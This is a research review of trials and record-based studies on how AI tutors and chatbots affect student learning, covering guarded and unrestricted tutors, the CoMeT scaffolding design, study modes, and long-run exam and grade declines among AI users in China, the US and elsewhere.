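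Students who had scored higher before the trial gained more, by about 0.2 SD for each additional SD in their earlier score. By that estimate, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student who started one SD below average gained about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading skills, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back.

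The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Teachers in both groups had the same training, but only the Gemini classes had structured lessons, which combined the AI with pair work and a planned discussion. Teaching in the comparison classes may also have been weak, since Sierra Leone has too few qualified teachers. A third group with the same structured lessons but a textbook in place of Gemini would have helped separate these explanations.

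Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025) found gains from an AI tutor at Harvard when they compared it with good teaching, so a weak alternative can't explain the result. *The emerging evidence on AI tutoring* (Hendrick, 2025) describes their randomized trial with 194 physics undergraduates. The researchers compared the tutor with *active learning*, in which students work on problems and discuss them in class. Active learning usually produces better results than lectures. Each student had one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor that the researchers had built for the course, in random order.

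Students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor as in class, judging by a test immediately after each lesson. AcademicJobs, a higher-education careers site, reports median scores of 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and an effect of 0.63 standard deviations. Students typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour in class, and reported feeling more engaged and motivated.

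This is the largest gain in any of these trials, but it comes from only two lessons at a highly selective university, with tests given immediately afterwards. It is also unclear whether students could have consulted an AI during the test, so the result is weaker evidence about unaided performance than the Turkish exam results.

### What the trials agree on

| Trial | Who controlled the AI's use | What the researchers measured | AI during the test | Effect |
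|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, unrestricted chatbot | Students, during set practice time | Exam in the same session | Barred | 17% lower |
| Turkey, guarded tutor | Students, within limits set by teachers | Exam in the same session | Barred | About zero |
| UMass | Students, with guidance | Course exams | Barred | No measurable difference |
| Maryland | Students, who could ignore it | Final course grade | No common test | −0.37 SD |
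| Tennessee | Teachers set the practice, students chose whether to ask | District test each term | Separate from Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers | Outside test after eight weeks | Use limited to lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Harvard | Researchers who designed the lesson | Test straight after the lesson | Unclear | +0.63 SD |

None of the AI tutors with guardrails lowered test scores, across trials in different countries, age groups and subjects. The clearest harm came from a chatbot that gave answers on request. Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, saw a similar pattern in more than 75 studies, most of them randomized trials. He concluded from the early ones that AI without guardrails harms learning, and found some cause for optimism in the later ones. But withholding answers was not enough to improve learning in Turkey, and students in Tennessee rarely consulted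 the tutor that withheld them.

The two clear gains came when a teacher or lesson designers decided how students would use the AI. In both cases, the AI took over some of the teaching, but students still had to work through the material. In Turkey, the teacher had already explained the topic, so the unrestricted chatbot could only take over the practice. The explanation for the short experiments was that AI does harm when it replaces practice that works. These trials suggest adding that AI may be able to replace even good teaching without harm, provided students still do the exercises. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a trial in which having AI choose the exercises, without explaining them, raised scores on a handwritten exam by 0.15 SD.

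This is a hypothesis and not an established rule, because there are only two clear gains, in very different places. Researchers could test it by giving the same guarded tutor to two groups of classes. Teachers would set the questions in one group, and students would use the tutor as they liked in the other.

The trials show more consistently that access to AI is a poor guide to how much students use it. In Maryland, 85% of students with access never opened the assistant, while in Sierra Leone, where teachers built AI into lessons, 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours. A trial that finds no effect from offering a tutor may therefore provide very little evidence about the effect of studying with one.

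## Tests of AI tutors and study routines that hold back or withdraw help

Withholding answers was not enough to raise exam scores in the Turkish trial. Few AI tutors both withhold answers and follow the contingent shift rule, which means giving more help after failure and less after success. Researchers have now built a chatbot tutor that does both. Others have changed how students practise or advised them on how to ask for help, and the clearest exam gain came from that advice. The chatbot that fades its help has not yet had a fair test, because its designers did not measure what people could do afterwards without it.

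### Withholding, raising and reducing help

*Scaffolding* now describes tutors that behave quite differently. A tutor may withhold the answer, give stronger hints after failure, or give lighter hints after success, and it may do one of these without the others. A tutor that only withholds answers will keep asking questions no matter how stuck the student is.

Most AI tutors only withhold help. Hou and colleagues cite CodeHelp, a programming assistant that withholds the solution, and CodeAid, which withholds runnable code. Another tutor gives the answer only after the student has shown that she understands, so a student who stays confused gets no extra help.

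Some older programs, including Wood and Wood's algebra tutor, adjusted how much help they gave, but they could easily check whether a step was right. A chatbot has to judge success from whatever the learner writes.

### How CoMeT adjusts its help

Hou and colleagues designed CoMeT to deal with this problem and presented it in September 2026. It runs in a web browser, with a chat tutor beside a sketchpad for plans and an editor for Python code. Learners plan a short program while the editor is locked, then write the code, and finally check their work.

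One task is to calculate a bus fare from the passenger's age, the time of travel and whether the passenger has a stored-value card. Children under 13 and people aged 60 or over pay $0.60. Everyone else pays $1.40, plus $0.30 if they travel before 9am or from 5pm. The card takes $0.20 off. A 30-year-old travelling at 8am without a card should pay $1.70.

The instructions deliberately leave the learner some things to work out, which Hou and colleagues call decision points. For example, she has to decide whether 9:00 itself counts as peak time, which fare a passenger aged exactly 13 pays, and whether the card discount comes before or after the surcharge. CoMeT keeps a list of the decisions she has not yet settled. It also keeps a separate count of how much help it is giving, which has three levels:

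1. name the decision and point to the words in the task that bear on it;
2. ask again with a specific hint;
3. work through a smaller problem of the same kind and ask her to apply the idea to her own.

If she still can't decide, CoMeT makes that one decision for her, explains its choice and moves on. (The paper's main text describes three levels, but some of the instructions printed in its appendix give the answer after two.)

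After each message from the learner, CoMeT updates the level of help by this rule:

- If she made use of the last help, next level = 1.
- If she did not, next level = current level + 1.
- If her message was about something the tutor can simply answer, next level = current level.

Here is how the rule might work over five turns of the bus-fare task:

| Turn | What the learner does | Level | What CoMeT does |
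|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks it to write the plan | 1 | Asks whether 9:00 is peak time and points to the words "before 9am" |
| 2 | Repeats her request | 2 | Asks again, with the hint that 8:59 is before 9am and 9:01 is not |
| 3 | Asks what a stored-value card is | 2 | Explains the card and leaves the level unchanged |
| 4 | Says she still doesn't know about 9:00 | 3 | Describes a cinema that is cheap before noon and charges full price at noon, then asks what that means for her rule |
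| 5 | Says that 9:00 is off-peak | 1 | Crosses that decision off and asks which fare a 13-year-old pays |

At turn 5 the help drops from level 3 to level 1, whereas Wood and Wood's tutor reduced its help one level at a time. If the learner had failed again, CoMeT would have chosen off-peak itself and then asked about the 13-year-old.

CoMeT fades its help on a small scale. Even Level 1 is a prompt, and the learner gets a prompt for every decision she hasn't settled. The count also restarts when she moves from planning to coding, so CoMeT doesn't gradually withdraw its help over weeks of practice, the way a teacher would.

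The hardest part is deciding whether the learner has used the help. CoMeT first checks her message and work for patterns its designers wrote for each decision. If these are inconclusive, a language model gives a one-word judgement, and if that is unclear, CoMeT counts a long enough message as success.

### A comparison of three tutors

Hou and colleagues tested CoMeT on adults recruited through social media, most in their early twenties. Each person did three Python tasks with three different tutors, in varying order, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The tutors were CoMeT, an unrestricted assistant that answered questions and wrote code on request, and a question-only tutor that never made its questions easier. CoMeT and the question-only tutor also had an emergency exit, which gave help outright if a learner said she was giving up or went through too many rounds without progress.

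| | CoMeT | Unrestricted assistant | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Learner's messages per session | 16.8 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to do the work | 50.4% | 51.1% | 23.7% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put a plan or code in the workspace | 48.1% | 23.7% | 9.2% |
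| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 25.3 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 6.1% | 59.5% | 16.0% |

People reported thinking harder with CoMeT than with the unrestricted assistant, and about as hard as with the question-only tutor, even though CoMeT wrote more code than either. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor can do much of the work and still leave the decisions to the learner. In the bus-fare task, for instance, CoMeT can write the line that adds the surcharge once the learner has decided what happens at 9:00. A ban on tutors writing code would prevent this.

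When people rated each tutor after using it, they found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor. But when Hou and colleagues asked at the end which tutor had been the most frustrating, as many people named CoMeT as the question-only tutor.

In the last row of the table, "surrendered the full answer" means that the unrestricted assistant produced the complete program, but for the other two tutors it means that the emergency exit opened. CoMeT's 6.1% therefore does not mean that learners rarely saw a finished program. By a more direct count, CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat 0.89 times per session, about as often as the unrestricted assistant (0.84). The 6.1% is more fairly compared with the rate for the question-only tutor, whose emergency exit opened in 16.0% of sessions.

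The experiment also can't show which tutor makes people more likely to quit, because Hou and colleagues analysed only the 131 people who finished all three tasks, out of 162 who began.

More importantly, nobody took a test without AI, so the experiment does not show that fading improves learning. Hou and colleagues say their design is least suited to measuring retention. They propose using CoMeT throughout a course, followed by a delayed test without it. To isolate the effect of fading, that study would also need a group using a version of CoMeT that raised its help after failure but never lowered it.

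### When CoMeT could safely reduce its help

CoMeT reduced its help 551 times, and Hou and colleagues examined 515 of these cases. Only 282 of those came after the learner had answered the tutor's question. In most of the others, the learner had pasted in a plan or program without replying, and sometimes they had just said that things were fine.

Hou and colleagues counted a reduction in help as successful if CoMeT did not later have to make the decision for the student. By that measure, the length and depth of the student's message made little difference. CoMeT later had to make 30% of the decisions still open after a full explanation, 26% after a pasted plan or program, and 20% after a bare assurance. The message's relevance mattered more. CoMeT had to step in 29% of the time when the message was about the decision at hand and 40% of the time when it was not, although the second figure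 is based on only 72 decisions.

This rule is useful to designers because a careful answer about the card discount does not show that the learner has understood the question about 9:00, though it would have passed for understanding under CoMeT's length test. But the measure of success is quite weak. A learner who says "it's fine" may have understood, or she may want the tutor to leave her alone. If she then stops asking for help, CoMeT has fewer chances to give her the answer, and the reduction looks successful either way.

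### Removing help, or advising students more

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, measured what happened when students lost AI help. It followed 1,625 students in ten courses who gave feedback on each other's work. For four weeks, software much simpler than a chatbot prompted them to improve comments that were too vague or lacked detail. The researchers then randomly assigned students to keep the prompts, lose them, get a checklist instead, or have both the prompts and the checklist.

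Students who lost the prompts wrote poorer feedback than those who kept them. This is evidence that they had relied on the prompts more than they had learned from them, although some may have known how to write a detailed comment and not bothered without a reminder. The checklist made up part of the difference, but adding it to the prompts was no better than the prompts alone. The study did not test fading, because the prompts stopped all at once.

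Researchers have also varied a different kind of scaffolding, the advice students get on how to use a chatbot. In *Scaffolding Generative AI as a Tutor* (2026), 175 first-year students in Germany did the same academic task with AI in a four-hour session. One group got a template for writing prompts, which asked for the goal, the context and any constraints. Another got the template plus guidance on refining prompts, checking sources and reflecting on the results, and the rest got neither.

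All three groups knew more at the end than at the start, with no significant difference between them. The study varied the instructions to students, but the chatbot could give as much help as they asked for and no support faded over time, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from scaffolding. There was also no group without AI, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot. It was a quasi-experiment in real classes, and students were not randomly assigned as individuals. The study suggests that a prompt template alone won't do much in one afternoon.

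### How much help chatbots give when left alone

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, measured how much help students got from a GPT-4o-mini chatbot whose only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. They analysed 14,637 responses to 203 students in an American university course on AI.

| What the response did | Share of responses |
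|---|---|
| Gave a complete solution | 55.2% |
| Explained an approach that the student still had to apply | 40.3% |
| Prompted the student to reason or try something | 2.0% |
| Gave a hint | 0.3% |
| Gave no real help with the task | 2.2% |

Lee and colleagues used the same model to sort the responses. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that the model had mislabeled solutions as explanations far more often than the reverse, so the true share of complete solutions is probably higher than 55%.

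Students most often followed an explanation with another question about the concept, and a complete solution with a request for the chatbot to write something else. This fits the idea that solutions encourage outsourcing, but students who already want the chatbot to do their work also ask for solutions.

The students sat three exams without AI. After Lee and colleagues accounted for earlier marks and the kinds of messages students sent, the average amount of help students had received barely predicted their exam scores. This is little evidence about whether less help would have been better, because nearly all the students received a great deal of it. Only 0.3% of responses were hints, so no group of students had learned mostly from hints.

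### How students get round the restrictions

A developer can instruct a chatbot to give hints, but students don't have to follow them. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. Four of the collections were benchmarks, which developers use to train and evaluate AI tutors. In most of these, a language model or an actor played the student. The other five came from real students using chatbots for their studies.

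Each chat received a score for how far the student followed the tutor's questions and suggestions, from +1 for a student who always follows the tutor to −1 for one who always sets her own direction. The benchmarks averaged between 0.59 and 0.80. Two tutors instructed to guide real university students averaged 0.30 and 0.36, and two chatbots without such instructions averaged about zero. A guided tutor at Khan Academy scored 0.68, but its collection of chats contained selected examples of effective use.

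In one chat, the tutor kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, then supplied it. Neagu and colleagues point out that students can ignore a chatbot's question without social consequences, whereas ignoring a human tutor's might seem rude. They also found only a weak link between how much a tutor scaffolded and how far students followed it.

The scores have some error, since a language model assigned them and human reviewers agreed with about 79% of them. But the difference between the benchmarks and real use is large. A tutor that does well with a cooperative simulated student may do much worse with a tired real student who has an assignment due.

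Neagu and colleagues don't assume that ignoring the tutor is harmful. A student may know exactly which fact she needs, or may have been stuck for hours before opening the chat. The student working on the bag-of-balls problem might skip the tutor's question about the first draw because she already understands it and wants to check her multiplication. Repeating the question would waste her time, so the tutor needs more information about her situation than the chat usually provides.

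Students can also turn off restrictions if the software allows it. Hou and colleagues cite a study by Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in which half of 885 students did so, and another in which pupils with a question-only chatbot went from doing the minimum to refusing to use it. CoMeT is designed to avoid this by always offering a way around its restrictions, and learners asked it to do the work as often as they asked the unrestricted assistant. But they were volunteers in a paid study and couldn't switch to another chatbot without leaving the study.

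Other students barely use the tutor. In trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools, pupils used it for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report.

### Study modes in ordinary chatbots

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all added study modes to their chatbots. ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in July 2025, is meant to give hints and guide students step by step. Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's learning mode are also meant to lead students with questions. These modes make guided help easier to get, but students have to choose them and can open an ordinary chat whenever they want the answer.

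There is little evidence on what students learn from these study modes. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Access* that few controlled classroom studies have tested whether such guidance improves independent work. The gain in Sierra Leone came with Gemini's Guided Learning, but teachers planned and supervised its use, and a student who turns the mode on at home would not have that support. There seems to be no comparable trial of the ChatGPT or Claude modes.

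### Three right answers in a row

Another approach is to change the exercise so that copying an answer helps the student little. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Teachers replaced one mathematics lesson with practice on a platform called NUMI and gave a short test about a week later.

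The researchers randomly assigned each student to practise with or without an AI tutor. They also assigned students either to move on freely after trying at least one question or to follow a *mastery* rule. The mastery rule required students to watch at least a minute of video and answer three questions in a row correctly, so a student who got past one question without understanding it still had to solve the next.

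Without the AI tutor, a student who made a mistake could see a worked solution, which FutureEd points out is easy to skim. With the tutor, which avoided giving direct answers, she got a walkthrough and could choose a step to look at more closely. In 8¼ ÷ 3¾, for example, she might review how to turn the mixed numbers into 33/4 and 15/4 before dividing. Students get fewer walkthroughs as they make fewer mistakes, so the design has a simple form of fading built in, although the experiment did not test that feature separately.

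Under the mastery rule, students did about 4.6 more questions on the first exercise than students who could move on freely, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 29 percentage points. But the rule did not clearly improve their scores a week later. Getting three in a row right in one sitting measures performance during practice, which here too was a poor guide to lasting learning.

Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed about one fewer question on the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right, especially under the mastery rule. The tutor seems to have helped them understand their errors but left them less time to practice.

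A week later, among students who had followed the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised. The two groups scored about the same on the equivalent question from a topic they had not practised, which makes it less likely that the AI group just had stronger students.

The gain is only marginally significant, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons. *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the experiment's analysis plan, centres on comparing each student's practised and unpractised topics. But 3 points is about as much as students gained from practising at all, so one lesson could hardly have produced a large effect. The results offer some support for combining an AI tutor with a mastery rule, and the next step is to run the same comparison for a whole term.

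### Advice on how to use a chatbot

*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) compared encouraging students to use an AI assistant with advising them how to use it. The students were taking a compulsory econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built them an assistant within ChatGPT, using lecture notes, exercises, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. All the students could use it, and nothing stopped them from using other chatbots.

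Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students got three messages promoting the assistant. The share who had used it rose by 11 percentage points, from about half, but midterm grades were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Before the final exam, Gallegos again randomly chose about half of the students and sent them three emails advising them to use the assistant as a tutor that reasons step by step and to verify its answers. The emails also included prompts for generating practice questions and feedback. Final-exam grades rose by 0.22 SD (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.41), and the share of students who passed rose by 13 percentage points from 65%.

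| | Promotion before the midterm | Advice before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 303 | 289 |
| Increase in share using the assistant | 11 points | 11 points |
| Effect on exam grade (SD) | +0.05 | +0.22 |

Use of the assistant rose by the same amount both times, so extra use alone probably doesn't explain the better final-exam grades. The business students took a two-part exam, and their gain was entirely in the open questions, which required worked reasoning. Their multiple-choice scores didn't detectably change. Students who got the advice were also more likely to say they had used the assistant fully as a tutor.

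The contrast between promotion and advice is less certain than the paper's title implies. Given the margins of error, the difference between 0.05 and 0.22 SD could be due to chance. The final exam also mattered more to students than the midterm, so they may have been more willing to act on any message. The advice may also have worked partly by reminding them to do practice questions, which would help with or without a chatbot. The control group got no emails about studying, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

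The benefit for students who took in the advice was probably larger than 0.22 SD, because about 35% of the control group said they had seen it too, often because a classmate had passed it on. After adjusting for this, Gallegos estimates a gain of 0.39 SD from seeing the advice. Either gain would be very large for an intervention of three emails.

Amanlou and colleagues gave students more training, in a four-week summer course on probability and statistics at the University of Tehran. Everyone studied under the same conditions for the first week, and then the researchers divided the students into three groups. One practised without AI, one used GPT-4o-mini freely, and one used the same model after training in six rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers, requesting one hint at a time and checking the model's output. Students took all quizzes and the final exam without AI.

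The training changed behaviour only moderately. Trained students followed an average of 3.2 of the six rules in their practice chats, compared with 2.4 for students who used the model freely. Few students in either group used the model to test themselves.

On the final exam, two weeks after the last quiz, the guided group averaged 70% and the other two groups averaged 56%. The difference is large but not statistically significant. The analysis included only 37 of the 57 enrolled students, and the researchers balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students randomly. They also moved four students between the two AI groups based on how they had used the model. Students who follow good advice are probably more diligent than those who ignore it, so moving them could have raised the guided group's average apart from any effect of the training.

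The Tehran students also rated their own understanding. After the last topic, those without AI overestimated their quiz scores by 17 points, those who used the model freely underestimated theirs by 14, and the guided group was off by 1. Each group had about a dozen students, so this is weak evidence that guidance helps students judge their own understanding more accurately. The result also counts against the idea that free use of a chatbot always makes students overconfident.

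*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a much larger trial, which left the design to teachers. It covered 42 instructors and 7,200 students in applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses. The researchers randomly assigned courses to use AI that the instructor had designed or to continue without it. Instructors had to choose their measures of learning before they knew their assignment, so they couldn't pick a flattering one afterwards. The trial supports the pattern from Sierra Leone and Harvard, where AI helped when someone had planned how students would use it. But the result averages across many instructors' designs, so it can't show whether the gain came from withholding answers, fading or something else in the courses.

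## Long-run records of students' own AI use

Most of the experiments and trials lasted between an hour and a term, and the researchers or teachers usually chose the AI tool. Such studies provide little evidence about what happens when teenagers pick their own chatbot and use it at home for years. School and company records can help because they cover many students before and after chatbots arrived. Three recent studies use monthly exams from a county in China, ten years of work on an American mathematics platform, and half a million grades from a university in Texas. All three found signs that many students now let AI do their homework. The first two also found worse results on tests taken without AI, while the third measured only grades.

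### Thirty months in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in autumn 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The bureau also supplied monthly closed-book exam results and weekly homework marks. Students collected and submitted the homework online, so the system recorded how long each assignment took.

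The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much one group changed with how much another group changed over the same period. Here is an invented example, with scores on a scale where students not using AI average 100:

1. Students who started using AI in January averaged 100 in December and 83 in June, a fall of 17.
2. Students who never used AI averaged 99 in December and 102 in June, a rise of 3.
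3. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes.

Effect = (83 − 100) − (102 − 99) = −20

Comparing each group with its own earlier score removes lasting differences between them, such as the AI users' one-point lead in December. Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes anything that affected everyone, such as an easy exam in June. Strömberg and colleagues did this for every starting month and averaged the results.

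The method assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the scores changed by similar amounts beforehand. In this county, the average exam scores of students who later used AI stayed within about 0.2% of the scores of students who never did, throughout the ten months before the first group started using it.

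| Outcome | Effect of using AI | Time to reach full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | About six months |
| Time per homework assignment | −30% (from 64 to 45 minutes) | About six months |
| Monthly exam score | −20% | About six months |
| College entrance exam score | −18% | About two years |
| High-school entrance exam score | −24% | About two years |

Each monthly exam mainly covered recent lessons, so a 20% fall means that students who used AI had learned less of the new material than classmates who didn't, not that they had forgotten a fifth of what they once knew.

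The entrance exams cover several years of lessons, so they come closer to testing whether students lose what they have already learned. Across all AI users, entrance exam scores were only 5% to 7% lower. The larger losses in the table apply to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Strömberg and colleagues explain that a student who started in January 2025 had learned most of the exam material before using AI. If that is right, students largely kept their earlier knowledge, which is evidence against a rapid loss of existing skills.

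The two-year build-up is less certain than the fall in monthly scores because the researchers had only one entrance exam result from after students started using AI. The students with two years of use were therefore also the earliest adopters, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. But on the monthly exam that same June, the loss stopped growing after six months of use, so early adopters don't seem to have been unusually vulnerable.

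Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5% on the monthly exams, while those who used it five hours or more lost 30%. The losses were largest in social sciences such as politics and geography (27%), followed by science and mathematics (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). Most experiments have been in mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may not cover the subjects in which students lose most.

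The top third of students by September 2022 exam scores lost 24%, and the bottom third lost 16%, but scaffolding theory suggested that struggling students would do worst with a chatbot that helps only when asked. Perhaps strong students had been learning more from their homework and so had more to lose by skipping it, but the study didn't test this.

### Doubts about the size of the loss

The starting dates come from a single survey, and some students had to recall dates from more than two years before. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. Scores didn't start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had commonly given dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would make the decline look more gradual than it was, without changing its eventual size. Some students may also have falsely denied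 using AI, but those who said they had never used it generally spent at least 50 minutes on their homework, so probably few of them were copying from a chatbot.

AI users and non-users had similar family backgrounds and earlier marks, but other events in their lives could still have differed around the time the users started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. The child might turn to a chatbot and also do worse at school, and a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the chatbot.

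Strömberg and colleagues answer that if shocks this damaging were common, they would also show up among students who weren't using AI. Only five such students in the sample had a fall of more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the full explanation and thinks they probably played a very minor role.

The loss on the monthly exams is 1.4 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 8th percentile. The figure is this large partly because it uses each student's average over seven or nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out in an average, so averages vary less than scores in a single subject, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger effect. In mathematics alone, a similar percentage loss (22%) is 0.84 SD, which would move an average student to about the 20th percentile. Demombynes compares the 1.4 SD loss with a 0.31 SD gain from AI tutoring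 in Nigeria, but the mathematics figure would be a fairer comparison.

The 1.4 SD figure can also make the loss look smaller because it uses the spread of scores over all 30 months, which includes the low scores of AI users. With the narrower spread from September 2022, before most students used AI, the same loss would be nearly 2 SD. The percentage is easier to interpret. The 20% loss is close to the 17% that Bastani and colleagues found with an unrestricted chatbot in Turkey.

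The size of the harm is harder to explain, because students saved so little time. Those with AI spent 2.2 to 2.8 fewer hours a week on this homework, only 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice teaches more per hour than other study, that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other work too, and that students who skip practice get less out of the next lesson. All three are plausible, but the records don't show how much each contributed.

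Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points out that the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams. This is a fair concern about the monthly exams, which teachers at each school wrote and marked. But scores also fell by about 23% on exams that used the same questions in every school in the county. The entrance exams are stricter still, because outside experts write the questions and two markers independently grade each written answer without knowing whose it is.

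The harm may be getting smaller. After five months of AI use, students' monthly exam scores were about 25% lower in early 2023 and 16% lower in June 2025. The loss shrank similarly among students who had all started in October 2022, so the trend isn't just due to a change in who was using AI. Students or teachers may have adapted, although a 16% loss is still large.

### AI users who kept up their homework time

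Students who used AI but still spent 50 to 65 minutes on each assignment scored about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. Their homework marks were higher, which suggests they were using AI for at least some of the homework. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the time most students spend learning, but not how much they learn in a given time.

Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that AI users do equally well or better after accounting for study time. Benjamin Riley objects in the essay *the 50 percent problem* that this comparison leaves out the main harm, which is that AI leads students to study less. Riley also asked Strömberg about a group of AI users in one of the paper's graphs who seemed to do especially well after spending at least 75 minutes on homework. Strömberg replied that there were only 20 of them, each in a single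 month.

Riley is right that the comparison leaves out the main harm, but it can still help explain how that harm happens. It doesn't prove that AI is safe for students who put in the time, because students chose how long to spend. Suppose a diligent student would take 70 minutes without AI and takes 60 with it. The comparison matches her with a less diligent student who takes 60 minutes without AI. If they get the same exam score, the first student may have lost the extra marks her diligence would have earned without AI. The AI users in this group had about average exam scores before they started, which makes a large difference in ability unlikely, but earlier marks don't fully measure diligence or help from parents.

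Some of these students had also started only recently and may hardly have used AI for homework yet. Even on the favourable reading, they learned no more than non-users in the same time, so the comparison gives no evidence that AI explanations improved their exam results.

Strömberg and colleagues warn against concluding that schools could solve the problem by requiring longer homework. If the students who kept spending as much time on homework did so because they knew how to learn with AI, others might need to be taught this too. If they did so because their parents supervised them, more supervision might work better.

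### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for AI use in records from ALEKS, an American platform for learning and testing mathematics. They did not know which students used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but it is much harder to use a chatbot for a graph problem, which requires reading a plot and moving points or lines on the screen.

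This is a difference-in-differences design that compares kinds of problems instead of groups of students. A change in teaching or the platform should have made students faster or slower at both kinds, whereas copying from chatbots should have made them faster mainly at word problems, and only after ChatGPT's release.

Using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025, the researchers estimated how much the time on word problems changed relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after the release:

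| Students | Change in time on word problems | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems stayed roughly stable. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so an existing trend can't explain the later speed-up on word problems. Older students do more of their work without an adult nearby, which fits the larger changes in high school and college.

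More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take this placement test at a campus centre with a supervisor, and others take it unsupervised. Across 12.2 million responses, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems on unsupervised tests but didn't change on supervised ones. If students had become quicker at solving word problems themselves, their times should have fallen on supervised tests too. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that students were using AI, although nobody observed them doing so.

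The evidence that these students learned less is weaker. The researchers measured what students remembered using extra questions that the placement test assigns at random, about one in every 30. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A student with a 60% chance of being right has odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and reducing those odds by a quarter, to 1.125, lowers the chance to 53%.

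This result rests on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions. The 95% range for the fall in odds is 2% to 44%, so the student in the example might end up anywhere from just under 60% to about 46%. The records also begin in mid-2020, so the whole period before ChatGPT was during the pandemic and its aftermath. Disrupted schooling could have affected word problems and graph problems differently in later groups of students.

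On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem instead rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues treat this reversal as evidence against other explanations for the decline on supervised tests. The rise is good evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but they would have done so whether or not they had learned less beforehand, so it doesn't show why scores fell under supervision.

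The students whose learning time fell were also different from those who took the placement test, so the researchers couldn't check whether students who rushed their practice later did worse. They didn't follow individual students over time either, so a lower score among new college students in 2025 than in 2021 could mean that the later students had never learned the material, rather than learned and forgotten it.

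Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth, Sina Rismanchian, once interned there. The company has a commercial interest in how people see AI and its own tests, but the findings don't make ALEKS look especially good, since students can apparently get through practice on it by copying.

In a FutureEd column, Rismanchian recalls using ChatGPT to polish the English in his papers. After several months, he writes, "I realized that I cannot write anymore." This describes the loss of an existing skill, which the ALEKS records can't detect, but it is one person's impression, not a measurement.

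### Half a million university grades

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied 507,076 enrolments (each is one student taking one course) in 319 courses at a selective public university in Texas. He used syllabuses published just before ChatGPT's release to calculate the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding, which AI does well. He then compared how grades changed between 2018 and 2025 in courses with higher and lower shares of these tasks.

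After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding than in courses with neither. But writing and coding made up at most about 36% of the work in three-quarters of the courses, and 24% on average. For an average course, this implies an extra rise of about 3 points. Across all the courses, the share of A grades rose from 44% to 48% between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025.

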